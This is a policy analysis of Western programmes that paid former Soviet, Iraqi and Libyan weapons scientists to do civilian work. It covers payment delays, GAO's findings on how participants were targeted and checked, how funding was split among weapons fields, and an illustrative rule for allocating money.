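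Many more offices and outside organisations handled IPP payments, with up to seven taking part in reviewing the work, approving the funds and processing the invoices. The programme had no treaty with Russia exempting it from tax, so it sent the money through the ISTC, the STCU or the Civilian Research and Development Foundation. For a project paid through the foundation, the American laboratory first had to approve the work. The department's headquarters then compared the invoice with the contract, its procurement office authorised payment, and two finance centres passed on the money.

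Scientists at nine of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed in 2007 said payments had arrived three months to a year late. One institute sent a security device for nuclear containers to an American laboratory in October 2006 and waited more than four months for payment. On a project to detect hidden explosives, the American company had to pay the Russian scientists itself until the government's share arrived. GAO chose its sample by judgement rather than at random, so nine out of 22 is not a reliable estimate for the whole programme. But Department of Energy officials accepted that delay was a serious problem.

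The department said it had introduced the checks to protect public money. When the department paid through the ISTC or the STCU, the centre released wages once the institute had shown that it had sent its results to the American laboratory. If the results then proved faulty, it was usually too late to stop that quarter's payment. Checking the results first avoided this risk but made honest scientists wait longer for their wages.

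Slow payments and stalled projects left a large sum unspent. In September 2007 IPP was holding about $30 million, $2 million more than Congress had appropriated for that year. The unspent balance had exceeded the annual appropriation in every year since 1998, and from 2003 to 2005 it was more than twice as large. One stalled project, to make cheap artificial legs, had $245,000 left because Russian customs had rejected a wrongly labelled testing device, which delayed the work for nearly a year. Another sat idle for three or four years after a larger company bought its American partner and lost interest. The department later moved about $15 million of unspent money into existing projects and told laboratories to justify continuing any project that had stalled for six to eight months.

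These delays matter because the grants could never outbid a foreign recruiter. At $21 a day, full-time project work brought in about $385 a month, while Iranian recruiters in the late 1990s reportedly offered $5,000. The grants could work only by giving scientists enough to live on at home if they preferred to stay. A scientist who has to wait a year for his pay still has bills, and may have to borrow or take other work. A recruiter who can pay at once then has an advantage, even with a modest offer.

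Part-time pay also left scientists dependent on other employers. In 2000 three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects at the Science Centers worked on them for 100 days or less, and some worked for only a few days. Someone who worked four days received $84, which replaced almost none of a salary. Working 100 days brought in at least $2,000, more than twice what an average Russian worker earned in 220 days, but the scientist still needed an employer for more than half of the working year. The grant was a useful supplement if his institute paid him regularly, but otherwise he had both a reason and the time to look for other buyers for his skills.

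The National Research Council nevertheless approved of part-time grants, which in 1996 covered about half of a researcher's time on average. It thought even part-time support encouraged openness and international collaboration. Spreading the money also brought more people into contact with the centre, which may be useful to a donor that wants early warning of trouble at an institute. The case for part-time grants is weaker if the aim is to replace a lost salary, and the council noted that the founders did not expect one or two years of support to change a career permanently.

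Late or partial pay did more harm when scientists could earn little elsewhere. By 2007 Russia's economy had recovered, and IPP described its payments as a supplement to existing salaries. One software project fell more than six months behind because key staff at the Russian institute had left for better-paid jobs. A year's delay in pay would have been much more dangerous in the mid-1990s.

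## Do the grants reach the people with the rarest and most dangerous skills?

More than half of the IPP participants whose payment records GAO examined in 2007 never claimed to know anything about weapons, and donors had little means of checking what the others claimed. To target money at the people whose skills would do the most harm if sold, donors had to know who those people were, but the governments concerned were reluctant to tell them.

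### How the programmes classified experience

IPP divided proposed participants into three categories:

- Category I: direct experience of researching, developing, designing, producing or testing WMD;
- Category II: indirect experience, through work on underlying technologies that could be useful in WMD;
- Category III: no relevant experience.

The Department of Energy required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to qualify for Category I or II through work they had done before 1991, and preferred two-thirds or more. But Category II was broad, so a project could meet the minimum without employing anyone who had worked on an actual weapon.

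The ISTC, the STCU and the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, which passed the money on to participants, asked for more detail. Before being paid, participants had to state whether they had weapons experience and, if so, choose a code for it. The ISTC and the foundation used nearly identical lists of just over 20 codes. Nine were nuclear and covered basic knowledge of weapon design, warheads, the separation of uranium and plutonium, heavy water, detonators, explosives, test equipment, reactors that make weapons material, and reactors for submarines and military spacecraft. Chemical and biological weapons had four codes each. The STCU had a single code for all nuclear weapons work but six for missiles and missile defence. Only the STCU had a code for people with no weapons background.

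The codes described a scientist's field but not how well he knew it or how few others did. Danilenko, the explosives expert who went to Iran, would have fitted the code for explosive substances and related equipment, but so would a much less experienced colleague. The codes also did not show whether someone had led a programme or when he had last used his skills. Even if scientists answered honestly, a donor could not have told from the codes which of two detonator specialists a foreign buyer would want more.

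The institute's director certified each participant's declaration, and then the ministry that oversaw the institute did the same. The declarations could still be wrong, because a director who wanted the grant had a reason to describe ordinary physicists as weapons experts, and a scientist who feared breaking secrecy rules had a reason to understate his experience.

### What the payment records showed

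GAO chose 207 of IPP's 929 projects by judgement, to cover different countries, laboratories, costs and stages of completion. It dropped 42 that had not yet paid anyone, 14 that were inactive, and 54 that were too old or had unreliable records, since the department had not collected lists of participants before 2000. For the remaining 97, GAO asked the American laboratories for each participant's name, institute, date of birth, weapons experience and pay, and filled the gaps from the records of the three organisations that paid them.

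Of the 6,453 people on these projects, 3,472, or 54 percent, claimed no WMD experience. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| Participants | People | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weapons experience | 2,981 | $15.0 million | about $5,000 |
| Claimed none | 3,472 | $10.1 million | about $2,900 |
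| All | 6,453 | $25.1 million | about $3,900 |

People who claimed weapons experience earned about 70 percent more on average than those who did not. But if the programme's purpose was to pay weapons scientists, reaching 2,981 of them cost $25.1 million, or about $8,400 each. About $3,400 of that $8,400 went to other people on the same projects. These figures leave out equipment, overhead and the American laboratories' share, so the full cost was higher.

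On 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60 percent of participants claimed relevant experience, which missed the department's own target. A $1 million project to develop a high-power accelerator paid 75 people, 66 of whom claimed no such experience. Projects missed the target partly because many of the American laboratories did not know the rule. Representatives of five of the 12 laboratories told GAO that they aimed for 50 percent, those of a sixth said 55 percent, and those of a seventh had never heard of a minimum.

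Congress had set a stricter condition for money available after fiscal year 1999, prohibiting the department from supplementing the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked directly on WMD or missiles to deliver them. The payments to people without such experience seem to conflict with this rule, although some of those people were probably technicians or support staff, whom the rule did not mention.

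Participants' ages provide a check that does not depend on their own accounts of their work. The records included 972 people born in 1970 or later, 15 percent of the total, who received about $3.6 million. They were 21 at most when the Soviet Union broke up, so they are unlikely to have contributed to its weapons programmes. The department had no rule against paying them, and the American laboratories disagreed about whether to include them. A representative of Argonne National Laboratory thought it reasonable to question anyone born from the mid-1960s onwards. Officials at Lawrence Livermore wanted to include scientists of any age, because older colleagues could pass on what they knew.

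Livermore's argument has some merit, since a young engineer who spent the 1990s in a warhead laboratory may have picked up a good deal of tacit knowledge. But it could justify paying almost anyone who worked at a weapons institute, so a programme that accepts it no longer has a way to choose among them.

### Why nobody could check the claims

The department told GAO that every project went through at least eight stages of review, and some through ten, to establish the participants' weapons experience. The American laboratory's project leader assessed the project first, followed by a board of laboratory representatives and then the board's chair. The department did a preliminary review, consulted other agencies, and approved the project. The body that paid the participants then confirmed their backgrounds, and the department did another review before work began. Multi-year projects were also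 reviewed each year, and military auditors examined a selection of projects.

Most of these reviewers had no independent information. The Russian government refused to supply CVs for scientists on projects that used the ISTC, and Russia and Ukraine increasingly resisted asking scientists to declare their weapons experience. Three American laboratory officials said Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdotes.

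The reviewers also relied on one another. Senior staff at five American laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to verify participants' credentials and considered this the department's job. The department usually checked only the main scientists on a project and a few of the people working with them. The Civilian Research and Development Foundation had never independently checked anyone's weapons background and did not think its contract required it to. The ISTC and the STCU both accepted the institute's certification, though the STCU also interviewed a sample of participants during its annual reviews. In the project files it examined, GAO found thorough written assessments of export controls but no written assessments of participants' weapons backgrounds.

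Even a careful review of the proposal would have missed people who joined later. The bioactive compounds project, which listed 27 people and paid 152, was an extreme case, but smaller projects had the same problem. The department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people for a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine. The project eventually paid 24 people, only five of whom had been on the original list. The foundation did not report staff changes to the department because it expected the American laboratory to do so.

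Some mistakes were found by chance. An official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms supported former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever done biological weapons work, and the department cancelled the project that month. In 2006 it had cancelled a Ukrainian project on fuel combustion, partly because too few participants had weapons backgrounds. It had approved that project 18 months earlier and spent about $76,000 on it. Before the approval, the State Department had questioned whether the Ukrainian institute had been involved in WMD.

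A third case shows that a missing declaration is hard to interpret. Military auditors reported in 2005 that 90 percent of the people on a $492,739 project to detect biological contamination had no WMD experience. The American laboratory replied that the auditors were wrong, because the Russians were under instructions not to discuss their weapons work. Yet payment records showed that the project leader and some of his colleagues had declared such experience to the foundation. The 54 percent therefore counts people who claimed no experience. Some of them may have had it, and other scientists may have claimed experience they did not have.

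### The department's reply

The Department of Energy objected that GAO had generalised from a sample chosen by judgement, and GAO had itself said that findings from the sample did not apply to the whole programme. The department also maintained that most IPP participants did have WMD experience, but GAO doubted that the department could have analysed all its payment records in the time it took to write its comments.

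Both sides' figures could be right. The department reported that IPP had supported 16,770 people by April 2007, so the sample contained about 38 percent of them. Assuming nobody appears twice, people with weapons experience would be a majority overall if just over 52 percent of the other 10,300 had it, which is quite possible. But that share would have to be about 69 percent for the whole programme to reach the 60 percent minimum the department had set for each project. The department had no lists of participants in projects before 2000 with which to prove its case.

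Even if most of the people IPP supported had weapons experience, as claimed, the cost per weapons scientist would still be high. IPP had spent about $309 million since 1994, or roughly $18,400 for each person it supported. If half of them had weapons experience, that comes to about $37,000 per weapons scientist, including the laboratories' work and equipment as well as wages.

The department also argued that projects could not succeed without some younger scientists. This is reasonable, since an experienced weapons designer may need assistants, programmers and people who know the civilian field. It explains why a project would include some people without weapons skills, but not why they outnumbered those who had them. The department agreed to improve its checks on participants' backgrounds.

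### How the State Department chose scientists

The State Department applied a different test to the Science Center projects it funded. According to GAO's 2001 review, American officials recommended rejecting any proposal in which fewer than half of the team were senior weapons scientists, unless another donor was sharing the cost. They considered senior scientists more dangerous than junior ones or technicians. When money was short, they favoured proposals with the most senior scientists, the best science or an institute of particular concern, so a project with rather weak science could win a grant because of where its team worked.

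By the end of 2000 the United States had funded 590 of these projects, which employed about 9,700 senior scientists. More than half of the people on the projects were senior, so the State Department seems to have kept to its rule overall. But like the Department of Energy, it could not verify anyone's experience independently and relied on the scientists' governments to certify it.

It also did not know what share of the weapons scientists it had reached. The Science Centers estimated that there were between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists in 1991, so 9,700 would be between 13 and 32 percent of them. Adding the other donors' projects brought the total to about 21,000 people, or between 28 and 70 percent. The State Department told GAO that anecdotal evidence suggested the share was about half.

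Even the highest of these figures would overstate how much support the scientists received. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, 3,156 worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked for more than 200 days.

The preference for senior people is also questionable. If Schweitzer was right that foreign buyers mainly lacked hands-on engineers and technicians, the rule favoured some of the people those buyers needed least. Technicians could still receive pay as part of a team, but including them did not help the team qualify.

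The White House budget office took a more favourable view in 2004. Its assessment, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, gave the State Department full marks for targeting on the grounds that officials used personal contacts, open sources and intelligence to confirm that researchers had relevant skills. Officials may well have learned more about certain people from intelligence than from the grant files. But the only evidence the assessment cites on this point is the Science Centers' published guidelines for classifying expertise, which do not show whether anyone applied them correctly.

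### Why the most valuable people may be hardest to reach

Both departments could choose only from the people whom institutes and governments put forward. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence were among those that had never submitted a proposal to the ISTC by 2001. GAO thought this a possible concern because Russia's intentions for its inherited biological weapons capability were unclear. The donors knew least about the staff of the most secret institutes, and a system for scoring proposals could not help them reach institutes that submitted none.

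An institute's director had a large say in who took part. He might keep his best people working on state orders, or divide a grant among staff who had little other income, whatever their skills. There is no direct evidence of how often directors held back key people. Donors would have found this hard to notice, because they saw only the names on the proposal and could not compare them with a full staff list.

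American law also barred IPP from supplementing the pay of anyone still working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. Congress had good reason, since American money might otherwise have supported such work. But the rule excluded the people whose skills were most up to date. The rule did not cover current work on nuclear weapons, and the Science Centers also allowed Russian scientists to continue such work for their institutes while on a grant.

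Congress also barred IPP from funding any scientist or institute that the Secretary of Energy found to have been in contact about WMD with a representative of a country of concern. The threat of losing funds may have discouraged such contact, but once it had happened, the department could no longer use an IPP grant to compete with the foreign offer.

Failing to reach the most skilled people matters less if they have secure, well-paid jobs. A warhead designer whose government values him and pays him on time has little financial reason to go abroad, whereas the missile engineers from Miass had useful skills and very low wages. A donor therefore has to know a scientist's circumstances as well as his skills, but the weapons codes didn't record his income or his prospects at home.

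IPP's targets gave it little reason to look for the scientists with the rarest and most dangerous skills. The department aimed to involve 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015, based on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 were at risk. It kept this target even after accepting in 2006 that the number at risk had fallen to about 35,000. The Arms Control Association criticised IPP for measuring progress by how many experts took part in any type of project. On that measure, a scientist at an open and cooperative institute counted as much as one at a secret institute, and was much easier to recruit.

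By 2007 the department believed that the danger of a mass exodus had passed and that foreign recruiters might now approach particular people. It had only recently begun its first systematic study of the risk at each institute, 13 years after the programme started.

### Finding individuals in Iraq

Iraq had far fewer weapons experts than the Soviet Union, which should have made targeting easier. The Washington Times (2003) reported in December that a State Department spokesman thought "hundreds" of people might be eligible for a new American programme, though other estimates ran into the thousands. The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program* (2003) listed the programme's aims as moving these experts into civilian jobs and discouraging them from leaving Iraq.

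The main account of what followed is Smallwood and Liimatainen's *Securing WMD Expertise* (2011). Peter Smallwood was the first executive director of the programme's Baghdad centre, so he knew it well but also had a stake in how people judged it. By the time of the American-led invasion in 2003, most of Iraq's weapons experts worked quietly in state-owned companies that also made civilian goods. The occupation authority broke up this system and moved about 50,000 employees to the Ministry of Finance, where they had little pay and almost nothing to do. This group included most of the country's WMD experts, though most of its members had never worked on WMD. The authority had also banned many senior experts from government jobs because of their rank in the Ba'ath Party.

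Nobody had a reliable list of Iraq's WMD experts. The list of about 500 names that the Iraqi government gave UN inspectors before the war left out some experts and included people who had never worked on WMD. The Americans therefore asked Iraqi scientists to identify their colleagues. About a dozen of the most senior scientists, most of whom had links to weapons work, formed a committee to recruit and vet members for the new Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry. The centre also recruited the former head of the Iraqi agency that had compiled the list for the UN. By June 2004 it had accepted another 40 experts, and within a year of Smallwood's arrival in August it had more than 120 members.

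This was probably a better test than a ministry's certificate, because senior scientists knew who had done what. They could still have favoured friends, and Smallwood and Liimatainen offer no independent check on the scientists' choices. American intelligence agencies seem to have vetted participants too. A leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009), announced that the agencies would no longer fully vet new participants.

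Some valuable people may have left before the centre opened. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* quoted Jonathan Tucker, a former UN weapons inspector, as saying in December 2003 that key scientists had already gone to Syria, Sudan and other countries. It also noted reports that the former head of Iraq's long-range missile programme had fled to Iran. The article does not establish what any of them did there, but the missile head's case suggests that a redirection programme can lose a lot by starting late when only a few people matter.

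Members of the centre received a monthly stipend, but most remained unemployed. Iraqi ministries hired two dozen of them, about one in five, and universities took a few more. Looters had stripped the factories and laboratories, in some cases down to the electrical wiring. The programme started with $2 million, but a further $20 million from the US government and $37.5 million from Iraqi funds never arrived. NTI reported plans for more than $100 million for 2003 to 2006 and found it difficult to trace how much went to employing scientists.

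Membership was also dangerous. Insurgents were looking for weapons experts, and in 2006 the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq publicly invited these experts to test biological weapons on American bases. Contact with the Americans made scientists more visible to the insurgents, who threatened some of them and killed others. Many members preferred to live on the stipend and avoid attention.

In 2009 the State Department counted just over 140 members and admitted that members used the centre's building mainly to collect their stipends. It planned to end the stipends by March 2010 and spend more on training, conferences and projects. It also wanted to include younger scientists who had relevant skills but had never worked on WMD. The new approach gave up much of the original focus on people with known weapons experience.

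The Department of Energy ran a separate programme in Iraq, which had spent about $2.7 million by May 2007, according to GAO. Its 29 approved projects included studies of radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Because of poor security, officials kept the projects short, and most had no commercial prospects.

### Libya and the laboratories' share

Libya gave up its WMD programmes in December 2003 while its government was still in power. The Department of Energy estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had dangerous knowledge, few enough to consider one by one. But because the Libyan government had promised to keep paying them, the department concentrated on converting the places where they worked. At Tajura, the former nuclear research centre, it helped scientists take up seawater desalination and water chemistry.

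American laboratories received 97 percent of IPP's Libya spending, for what GAO described as management and oversight. The remaining $24,000 or so came to $120 for each of the 200 scientists. The department pointed out that, under the law's wording, the 35 percent limit applied to IPP's total funds for the year, but elsewhere it had applied the limit to every project.

The scientists may have received help despite the low figure, since they still had salaries and the State Department had its own programme in Libya. Badr, writing for the news site SciDev.Net in 2011, put American support for former nuclear scientists there at $2 million a year, though the support seemed to have stopped when fighting began that February.

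A State Department official told Fox News that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had given the Americans fairly free access to nuclear scientists and research biologists but had restricted contact with chemical specialists. Libya had produced only chemical weapons in quantity, including about 23 tons of mustard agent. So even with a target group of 200, the Americans had less access to the specialists with the most practical experience.

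As in Iraq, the work became more general over time. In a presentation on its work in both countries, Sandia National Laboratories (2011) listed building up the local science and technology community and reducing the "brain drain" among the programme's goals. Both goals could be worthwhile, but a donor can pursue them without finding the people who know how to make weapons.

### Whole teams or named individuals?

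The former Soviet programmes mostly funded teams at institutes, while the Baghdad centre chose individuals. Team grants suited the Soviet successor states because the institutes still existed and their managers were still in charge. A donor could involve thousands of people without knowing their names in advance, and the scientists had laboratories to work in. But the institute controlled the list of participants, and much of the money went to people without weapons skills. On GAO's 97 projects, paying only the declared weapons scientists would have cut the wage bill by 40 percent, assuming those scientists could have done the research alone.

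Choosing individuals avoids much of that cost, but it requires good information about a small group of people, some of whom will not want to be found. The donor must also provide everything an institute normally would, including a workplace and colleagues. Iraq's centre could pay its members but could not rebuild a pesticide factory for them to work in, so it did something to retain most of them but very little to redirect them.

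The better method depends partly on what a buyer needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument favours funding teams, but if a buyer needs only one specialist, a donor can fund hundreds of teams and still miss that person. A programme could combine the methods by funding a team on condition that named people do a substantial share of the work. The State Department came close to this when it favoured proposals with many senior scientists, but nearly half of the senior scientists it paid in 2000 worked 50 days or less.

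People who have lost their institutes or moved abroad have to be selected individually, because a team grant cannot reach them unless a new institute first takes them in. The State Department was still using individual selection in May 2025, when *Denying U.S. Adversaries Access to Sensitive Nuclear, Missile, and Advanced Technical Expertise*, from its Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation, invited applications to work with displaced scientists, technicians and engineers who have such skills.

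## How is the money divided among nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields?

By the end of 2013 the ISTC had committed $879 million to research projects, according to ISTC (2013). The largest share, 28 percent, went to biotechnology, medicine and agriculture. Nuclear reactors and fusion received 13 percent, chemistry 6 percent, and aerospace and transport 3 percent. The ISTC classified projects by research topic, so these figures do not show which weapons the scientists used to make. For example, it counted a warhead design team's work on artificial legs as biotechnology.

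### Funding by topic

The table compares new projects in 1999, 2005 and 2013 with the total for two decades. The percentages for 1999, 2013 and the whole period are calculated from the amounts in the annual reports, with some small categories combined. The 2005 percentages come from an ISTC chart, which does not show whether they are shares of money or of projects.

| Topic of research | 1999 | 2005 | 2013 | 1994–2013 |
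|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology, medicine, agriculture | 26% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Environment | 12% | 14% | 12% | 16% |
| Fission reactors and fusion | 13% | 12% | 17% | 13% |
| Physics | 16% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Materials | 8% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Chemistry | 3% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Space, aircraft and surface transport | 8% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Everything else | 15% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| New funding | $42.6 million | $51.3 million | $9.0 million | $879.0 million |

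In 1999 biology had only recently become the ISTC's best-funded field. ISTC figures reprinted by the Arms Control Association put it fifth in 1997, with $2.4 million, behind the environment ($7.8 million), fission reactors ($7.4 million), physics and instrumentation. In 1999 it received $11.1 million. Up to the end of 1998 it had accounted for only about 10 percent of all the money the centre had committed.

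The 2013 column needs more caution than the others. It covers just 31 projects, so a few grants could move a field's share by several percentage points, and by then the centre was closing its Russian operations. The table also leaves out the much smaller STCU, whose approved funding NTI put at about $109 million in the early 2000s.

### Topics and weapons backgrounds

The ISTC coded each project by subject. Radioactive waste treatment, for example, has an environmental code, although the people who know most about it come from the nuclear industry. Money for "environment" could therefore pay nuclear scientists, chemists or biologists, and the totals alone do not show which.

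The list of grants in the ISTC's report for 1999 gives a better idea of how the money was divided among weapons fields, because it names the lead institute for each project. Governments funded 32 projects under biotechnology and life sciences that year, for $6.4 million. Three of them went to the warhead design centre at Snezhinsk, for work on artificial legs, treating disease with local heating, and health risks near nuclear sites. A fourth, on an artificial kidney, went to Avangard, a plant in Sarov that had assembled warheads. The four projects together received $1.3 million, a fifth of the biology money. Vector and the institute at Obolensk, two of the main laboratories of the Soviet biological weapons programme, received $0.6 million from the same list.

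The two warhead design centres, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, led projects worth $7.1 million in 1999, a fifth of the list's total. Those projects appear under ten of the list's 13 headings, including space and manufacturing. The two centres may have received somewhat more or less than this, because a lead institute can share its grant with others and receive part of grants led elsewhere. But nuclear weapons institutes clearly received much more than the 13 percent listed under reactors and fusion.

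Missile engineers are the hardest group to trace in the accounts. Energia, which built rockets, had a grant for prostheses that was listed under manufacturing, and the Keldysh centre, which researched rocket engines, had one for cleaning gases that was listed under chemistry. The space category, in turn, included a study by the warhead designers at Sarov of debris hitting spacecraft. Even so, the 3 percent for space, aircraft and transport looks low. Schweitzer thought that half of the 60,000 specialists with dangerous skills had worked on missiles and aerospace, and the Miass engineers were the largest group that a foreign government is known to have tried to hire. Unless much of the money for materials and instruments went to missile teams, the donors gave this group less than its numbers warranted.

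The centre asked participants for their weapons experience before paying them, so it could have shown how the money was divided among the four fields. Its annual reports, however, count participants by country and days worked, not by weapons background.

### Funding by country

Russia received $667 million of the ISTC's $879 million up to 2013, or 76 percent, and Kazakhstan came next with 9 percent. Armenia, Georgia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan shared nearly all the rest. Russians made up 81 percent of the 75,075 scientists paid. Over 80 percent of the projects in the Department of Energy's IPP programme also focused on Russian institutes, most of them nuclear.

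This pattern broadly follows the location of the Soviet weapons complex, but the sums per person do not. The 60,760 Russians received an average of about $7,100 in grants, while the 626 Tajik scientists received about $9,000 and the 3,336 Armenians about $8,500. The differences may reflect longer projects in the smaller countries. There is no sign in these figures that donors paid more where weapons skills were rarer.

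The change in countries also helps explain the change in fields. Russia received no new projects in 2013, while Kazakhstan received more than half of the money. The ISTC's Kazakh projects had mostly been in biotechnology, reactors, chemistry, the environment and medicine. Physics, in which the Russian design centres had been strong, received no new grants. Biology's share therefore rose to 50 percent partly because Russia left, not because of a new judgement that biologists had become more dangerous.

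### Why biology came later

Ronald Lehman, who chaired the ISTC's board, recalled in the 2013 report that the centre had at first concentrated on nuclear science. Western governments knew far more about the Soviet nuclear complex than about the biological weapons programme. They had negotiated with Moscow about nuclear weapons for decades, American and Russian designers had already met, and the locations and employers of the closed cities were known. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it had to hide its biological programme, partly in institutes that also did civilian research. Donors who wanted to help the programme's staff first had to find out which institutes had been involved, and then had to worry that the weapons work might be continuing.

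The people on the Russian side of the ISTC also came largely from the nuclear field. In 2005 its coordinator still worked at the Federal Agency for Atomic Energy, and both Russian members of the scientific committee, Evgeny Avrorin and Yuri Trutnev, were veteran warhead designers. An atomic ministry could represent its own institutes and had good reason to put them forward, but it had no authority over laboratories that answered to the health or defence ministries.

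Biology was never excluded, though. Vector began its first two ISTC projects in 1995, on vaccines against hepatitis A and measles. It finished the hepatitis A project in 1998 and became the only Russian producer of that vaccine. The sharp rise came after 1997. That year the United States added an effort to redirect biological weapons scientists, and in the middle of the year the ISTC opened its partner programme. Either change could have brought in more biology, and the accounts for 1999 suggest that the partner programme mattered a good deal. Partners spent about $4.7 million of their $8.0 million on biology that year, while the funding governments spent only 19 percent of theirs on it, almost the same share as on physics.

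Most of Vector's partners were American government agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Agriculture and the Pentagon's research agency. The partner money was therefore often another way for the American government to carry out its policy, and was not evidence that industry wanted what the biologists could make.

The new projects gave foreigners access to places that had been closed to them. In August 1999 an American senator looked at anthrax cultures in Obolensk, and in 2005 Senators Richard Lugar and Barack Obama visited a plant disease institute near Moscow. These visits were useful to donors who had known very little about the laboratories. But visitors saw only the rooms they were shown, and some of the Ministry of Defence's biological institutes stayed out of the programme.

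Some of the biology money went to securing institutes rather than redirecting scientists. From 1999 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid nearly $18 million for 14 projects to improve safety and physical security at Russian institutes, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. Each cost about $1.3 million, four times the average ISTC project. Locks and alarms may be a cheaper way than grants to reduce the risk of dangerous microbes being stolen, but they do not move microbiologists into new careers. The ISTC probably recorded these projects under biotechnology, in which case the category overstates how much work and pay biologists gained.

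By 2005 the centre described biology as a higher priority than before. It reported that some people considered bioterrorism and the spread of biological weapons a greater threat than nuclear or chemical proliferation, and Canada had started a large series of workshops on laboratory safety. Chemical weapons specialists received less attention. Chemistry received only 6 percent of the money over two decades, though some chemists would have worked on environmental projects or on destroying chemical weapons. Schweitzer's estimate of the workforce combined chemical and biological specialists, so it does not show whether 6 percent was too little.

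### What decides the division

Institutes sent in proposals and each donor chose which ones to fund, so the division among fields is the result of several hundred separate choices a year. The donors did not set a budget for each weapons field in advance.

The donors' priorities differed a great deal. In 1999 the United States was the sole funder of $4.4 million of biology projects, a third of its contribution to the government-funded programme, and of $0.3 million of work on fission reactors. The European Union was the sole funder of $1.6 million of biology projects, a tenth of its contribution, and of $2.2 million of work on fission reactors. Japan funded no biology and put about a third of its money into two reactor projects on nuclear fuel. Europe and Japan had obvious reasons to care about reactor safety and fuel, whether or not the scientists involved were likely to sell secrets.

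Events in the news also affected which fields received money. In March 1999 the board created a programme to deal with the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Eight of its 14 grants went to nuclear power stations. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, American money paid for meetings between Japanese specialists and Russians who had worked on the aftermath of Chernobyl, and the two Science Centers then found support for at least six related projects. Canada joined in 2004 and, according to the ISTC, provided $8.8 million in its first year for 39 projects in biotechnology, the environment, chemistry and physics. It left at the end of 2013. In ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* (2012), Lehman wrote that projects had increasingly followed member governments' priorities and not only researchers' interests.

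Commercial demand had less influence than the centre's publicity might suggest. Partners supplied about 19 percent of new funding in 1999, 42 percent in 2005 and 62 percent in 2013, but government bodies supplied 92 percent of the partners' money up to 2013. Partners outside government contributed the other $24 million, or 2.7 percent of all project funding. Companies and laboratories could still bring work to scientists with an unusual skill they wanted. In 1999 the oil company Mobil signed a $330,000 agreement with Snezhinsk and two academy institutes for software to model the flow of oil through rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wanted parts for its new collider, and the designers at Snezhinsk could make them. Their $1.2 million grant for a tracking system was the second largest on that year's list.

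Scientific merit mattered because the advisers judged whether a project was sound. This favoured institutes with strong research groups and good foreign contacts. It may also have helped security, since able scientists are more likely to stay for work they find interesting. But scientists whose skills nobody would misuse can also write excellent proposals.

Finally, a field could receive money only if its government was willing to open it. ISTC (2021) says that Russian ministries and scientists took part in choosing projects. Because projects needed the host government's consent, the atomic ministry could easily promote its institutes, and the defence ministry could easily keep its biological institutes out. ISTC (2021) also says that much of the roughly $1.5 billion invested in Russia went to biology and public health, which is consistent with the table if "much" means more than a quarter.

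### A rule for dividing the money

A donor concerned only with the spread of weapons skills could compare fields by a simple calculation. For each field it would estimate five things:

- *N*, the number of critical people, meaning those whose skills a buyer would most need;
- *p*, the chance that one of them will pass on those skills if there is no grant;
- *H*, the harm that one such transfer would do;
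- *e*, the share of transfers that the grants would prevent;
- *C*, the cost of the grants.

The harm prevented per dollar is then *N* × *p* × *H* × *e* ÷ *C*, and the donor should spend first where this is highest. The numbers below are invented to show the working. Harm is scored on an arbitrary scale where one nuclear transfer is 100.

| Invented estimate, for five years | Nuclear | Biological |
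|---|---|---|
| Critical people (*N*) | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of transfer per person (*p*) | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per transfer (*H*) | 100 | 60 |
| Share of transfers prevented (*e*) | 30% | 25% |
| Cost (*C*) | $6 million | $5 million |
| Harm prevented per $1 million | 10 | 6 |

In the nuclear field, 200 people each have a 1 percent chance of making a transfer, so two transfers are expected. At 100 points of harm each, they would do 200 points of harm. The grants prevent 30 percent of that, or 60 points, and cost $6 million, which works out to 10 points per million dollars. Two transfers are also expected in the biological field, but they would do 120 points of harm. The grants there prevent 30 points for $5 million, or 6 points per million, so the nuclear field ranks first.

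Now suppose the biologists' chance of transfer is 4 percent instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. The expected transfers double to four, and the grants prevent 60 points of harm, or 12 points per million. Biology now ranks first, as it does whenever the biologists' chance of transfer is above about 3.3 percent.

In the 1990s, nobody had enough evidence to tell whether the figure was 2 percent or 4 percent. The known cases, about 0.1 percent of specialists, were probably an undercount. A donor who heard in 1998 about Iranian business cards in the biological institutes could reasonably have doubled its estimate for biologists, while another who found the story unconvincing could reasonably have kept its estimate unchanged. The two donors would then have funded different fields while following the same rule.

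Other changes reverse the order just as easily. If guards and travel controls already kept most nuclear designers at home, the grants might prevent only 15 percent of nuclear transfers, and the nuclear figure would fall to 5. It would also fall to 5 if half of the nuclear money went to colleagues without weapons skills, because reaching the same 200 people would then cost twice as much. GAO's findings on IPP make this second possibility a realistic concern.

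The rule also has two limits that better estimates would not remove. It treats each transfer as separate, though a team can be worth far more to a buyer than the same number of strangers. It also gives an average for a whole field, though the first million dollars will probably do more good than the sixth. A careful donor would therefore fund the top-ranked field only until another million would do more good elsewhere. The poor quality of the estimates is a further reason to spread the money.

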